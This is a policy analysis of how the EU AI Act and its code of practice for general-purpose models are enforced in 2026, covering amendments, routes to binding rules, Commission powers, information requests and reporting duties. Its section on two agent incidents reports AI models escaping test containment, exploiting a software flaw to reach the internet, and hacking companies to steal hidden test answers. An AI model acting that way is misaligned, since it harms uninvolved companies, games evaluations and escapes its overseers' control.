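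The Council of the EU (2026) compiled written comments from twenty-one member states on the second compromise text. The comments covered many subjects. Slovenia, for instance, supported Spain's efforts to ban the generation of malicious content, and Ireland wanted a separate definition of a financial institution. It is not clear that any government or party disputed Article 56(6).

The Commission lost little by giving up the power, because most large Western developers had signed the code voluntarily and forcing it on Meta would have risked a legal challenge and a dispute with Washington. This is an inference from the circumstances, and the official explanation is more technical.

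That explanation is in recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the recital, the Commission should set uniform conditions by implementing act only where "strictly necessary". Codes do not need that kind of approval because they have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". The recital also says providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", which supports Peukert's view that a published assessment is enough.

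The recital says that providers may rely on a code under Articles 53(4) and 54(2). The drafters evidently meant Article 55(2), since Article 54 deals with the EU representatives of foreign providers. The mistake should do no harm, because the articles, not the recital, give providers the right to rely on a code.

Recital 41 contradicts the common claim that signing the code creates a presumption of conformity. It describes the effect of codes that have no implementing act, so it does not settle what general validity would have meant.

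Signatories lost nothing through the amendment, and companies that had not signed gained some certainty because the Commission can no longer try to make the code compulsory by approving it.

The same regulation gave the AI Office more power to supervise AI systems. The Office already supervised systems whose developer had also made the underlying model. With certain exceptions, it now also supervises systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. If SpaceX built a product on a model from xAI, which it now owns, the Office would normally supervise both the product and the model.

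### The remaining routes to binding detail

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are still broad, and the EU has four general ways to make them more precise.

| Route | Condition | Effect on providers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | The Commission requests a standard, a European standards body writes it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it | Optional, but whoever follows it gets a presumption of conformity | No request for general-purpose models |
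| Common specifications | The Commission has requested a standard, but the standards bodies refused, were late or did inadequate work, and no standard is expected soon | The same presumption; a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent | Unavailable, because there has been no request |
| Common rules under Article 56(9) | No code was ready by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office finds the code inadequate | Rules for all providers | Unavailable while the code counts as adequate |
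| Amendment of the Act | The Commission proposes it, and the Parliament and the Council agree | Whatever the legislators decide | The July 2026 amendment did not add the code's measures |

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a duty to request standards "without undue delay", but only for the rules on high-risk systems.

Recital 41 does not list Article 56(9) among the powers to be removed, so the Commission could still write common rules if the AI Office later found the code inadequate. Such a finding would be awkward because signatories would lose the method of compliance the Commission had encouraged them to use. The Office's first regular review of the code is due in 2027.

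Amending the Act is the closest equivalent to how Basel standards become law. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for the EU, but its main purpose was to lighten and postpone duties. A proposal to turn the code's measures into law would probably meet more resistance, including from companies that signed the code because it was voluntary.

Article 93 provides another route, by which a voluntary measure in the code could become compulsory for a single provider without new legislation. If the Commission has serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce it, and can first discuss possible measures with the provider. The provider might offer, for example, to test its most capable models only on computers with no internet connection, and the Commission can make that promise binding by a formal decision. By early December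 there was no public sign that the Commission had used this power.

### The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now, through the AI Office, request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines. The Basel Committee's assessors have no comparable powers over individual banks.

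The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. It specifies the technical means a provider must use to give access to its model, and it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must open formal proceedings. The provider can then see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings. The Commission can investigate and ask questions without opening proceedings.

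Older models have until August 2027 to comply, so a company could face enforcement over a model it released in September 2025 while still having a year to fix one it released in July 2025.

The other limit is that EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so the Commission will probably be able to fine a company only for a failure that happened or continued after 2 August 2026.

The AI Office also opened new channels for receiving information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on a model to report its provider. The whistleblower tool implements a recommendation by the chairs of the code's safety chapter.

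### Who received the first requests

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent providers a document titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed two days later that some developers of the "most advanced" models were among the recipients, but did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

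The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how companies protect their models and infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access external testers get, and what companies do with their recommendations.
- **Monitoring:** how companies follow the use of a model after its release.

All three correspond to commitments in the code. The questions about outside evaluation are the most revealing, because only the code expressly requires it. The Commission can ask about outside evaluation without requiring it, but a provider that has not signed the code will find it hard to argue that the subject does not concern the Commission.

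The Commission also asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the compulsory summary of their training content or had not answered earlier informal questions.

The companies must answer. If one does not, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine for not answering, separate from any penalty for breaking the Act's other rules.

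### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission said in its 2025 guidelines that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information. It has not published a list of recipients that would show whether this happened, but its statements and the numbers give some indication.

Virkkunen said the safety requests did not go to all providers, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Those providers are not necessarily signatories of the code, but the two groups probably overlap, since the Office already receives regular reports from signatories of the Safety and Security chapter.

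The copyright requests reached companies that had not signed the Copyright chapter. Only 21 companies were on the list of full signatories in August 2026, and xAI had not signed that chapter, so if more than 30 companies received the questions, at least ten of them had not signed it. The Commission's stated reason for choosing companies was that they had failed to publish the summary or to reply, not that they had not signed. A signatory could have failed to do the same things.

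Signing has not spared companies from formal requests either. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only providers that press reports have named as recipients, both signed the whole code. So far, a company's conduct appears to matter more than whether it signed. This could change once the Commission has to judge a non-signatory's alternative methods, which it had not done publicly by early December.

### The two agent incidents

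In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that two models, including one called Sol, escaped from a secure test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They were trying to cheat on a test by stealing the hidden answers.

On 30 July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by the next day, according to Foo's Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

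Both companies also gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

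The Commission also sought scientific advice. On 9 October the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on models that escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that wrote the code, is on the panel.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act, as quoted in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over either case.

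The exemption covers a model only until its release, so it would not cover further tests of Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU. It may therefore apply to some of the models involved and not others.

The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions". This exclusion probably does not cover a test in which the model accidentally attacks an actual company, because the Act associates real-world testing with a written plan that sets out its aims, duration and location in advance. However, one could argue that the attack itself turns the test into a real-world one.

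The Commission may have a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development of a model as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the word "development" would have little meaning. The two provisions could be reconciled by reading them to mean that a company with no model on the market has no duties, while a provider that already sells one must also control the risks of its continuing work on it. Similarly, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

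The code makes the companies' position more awkward, although it does not resolve this dispute, because a voluntary text cannot extend the scope of a law. Signatories have promised to assess the risks of losing control of a model and of large-scale cyberattacks, and the incidents involved a loss of control and unauthorised hacking. A signatory can argue that the Act did not apply to its test, but it can hardly argue that it had not been asked to consider these risks.

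### What the incidents showed about reporting

JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed EU officials of their incidents. The code is meant to produce such reports, and it may have contributed to these.

The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", but its definition has no separate category for cybersecurity breaches. It does cover the other harms on the code's list, such as deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure. A model that breaks into a company's servers to copy the answers to a test may have caused none of those harms. Under the code, providers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if it causes no other harm on the list.

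A developer that had not signed could more easily have decided that it had nothing to report. The two signatories had clearer instructions, but they may also have had other reasons to come forward. For example, Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its systems, and its co-founder at first suspected a leading AI laboratory.

The episode also exposed weaknesses in the code's reporting rules. At first only the company knows when it learned of its model's involvement, so an outsider cannot tell from a public announcement whether it reported on time. The Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been, so it evidently did not consider the first reports complete.

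The location of the victims also complicates reporting, because the duties in Article 55 concern systemic risks at EU level. The Commission had to ask whether the attacks had hit any organisation in the EU. An agent that reaches the internet can attack a server anywhere, and the company may not know at first where the victims are. Waiting to find out before reporting would defeat the purpose of a five-day deadline.

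### The position in December

The Commission had not fined any provider under these rules by 6 December 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

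Opening proceedings would start the procedure that can lead to a fine and give the companies the right to see the evidence. It would not mean that either company had broken the law. The case could also produce the first official answers on the research exemption and on how much credit a signatory deserves for the code. If the Commission imposed a fine, the EU's Court of Justice could review it.

The cases will test the code as well as the companies. The Commission can compare what each company did with the containment, testing and security measures in its own framework. If a company followed a framework that the AI Office had received without objecting, the Office may have to explain why it did not object. If the company departed from its framework, having signed the code will help it little.

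### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories and the AI Office also work towards a consistent reading of the code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. Without a consistent reading, each company could interpret a vague measure such as the "safety margin" differently.

The AI Act does not mention the Taskforce, so its conclusions cannot change a provider's duties or bind the Commission. But if the signatories and the Office agree on how to interpret a measure, officials will probably use that interpretation when they examine a signatory, and may consider it when they examine a company that never signed. Meta has no seat in these discussions, which is one of the less visible disadvantages of refusing to sign.

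The arrangement has the same weakness as the separate workshops for providers during the drafting. Regulated companies discuss what the rules mean with the officials who enforce them, and writers, researchers and campaigners are not signatories. Regular contact can make supervision better informed or more lenient, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

### Evidence on whether signatories keep their commitments

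The European Commission's view of signatories is favourable but general. In its answers on the start of enforcement, it writes that most of the relevant providers of advanced models "have signed and are implementing" the code. It also reports receiving information from providers since August 2025 and holding technical discussions with them about their risk management. Unlike the Basel Committee, which grades countries, the Commission does not grade signatories. It also does not say which measures it checked, so its statement is weak evidence about any particular company.

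Officials were less satisfied in the spring. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) quotes an AI Office official who said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming, but larger ones hesitated to share information, such as the summary of training content.

That summary is the easiest item for outsiders to check. Euractiv found that many developers had supplied only superficial information or none. The Act, not the code, requires the summary, so a poor one does not prove that a signatory broke a commitment. But Euractiv's findings show that some companies did the minimum, or less, during the year when the Commission could not fine them.

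An independent assessor who wanted to score the signatories would soon run out of public material:

| Subject | What the public can see | What only the company and the AI Office can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training content | The published summary | Details that the template does not require |
| Safety framework | A summary, if the company considers one necessary to reduce systemic risk | The unredacted framework |
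| Tests before release | A summary on the same condition | The full model report with test results and examples |
| Incidents | Whatever the company announces | The reports and their dates |

A score based on the middle column would measure openness more than safety. A company with poor tests could score well by publishing long documents, while a careful company that published little would score badly. The Basel Committee's assessors avoid part of this problem because they examine laws, which are public.

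Most of the information the AI Office receives also comes from the companies. Uuk describes a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders in which the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify such claims independently, for example about how much computing power a company uses and the results of its tests. They also call for full enforcement of both the Act and the code, including fines and the removal of models from the market.

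The Commission has the legal power to verify these claims by evaluating models itself, but it may not have enough staff to do so often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral. Still, a few large investigations could occupy a small office for months, and the companies it supervises release new models several times a year.
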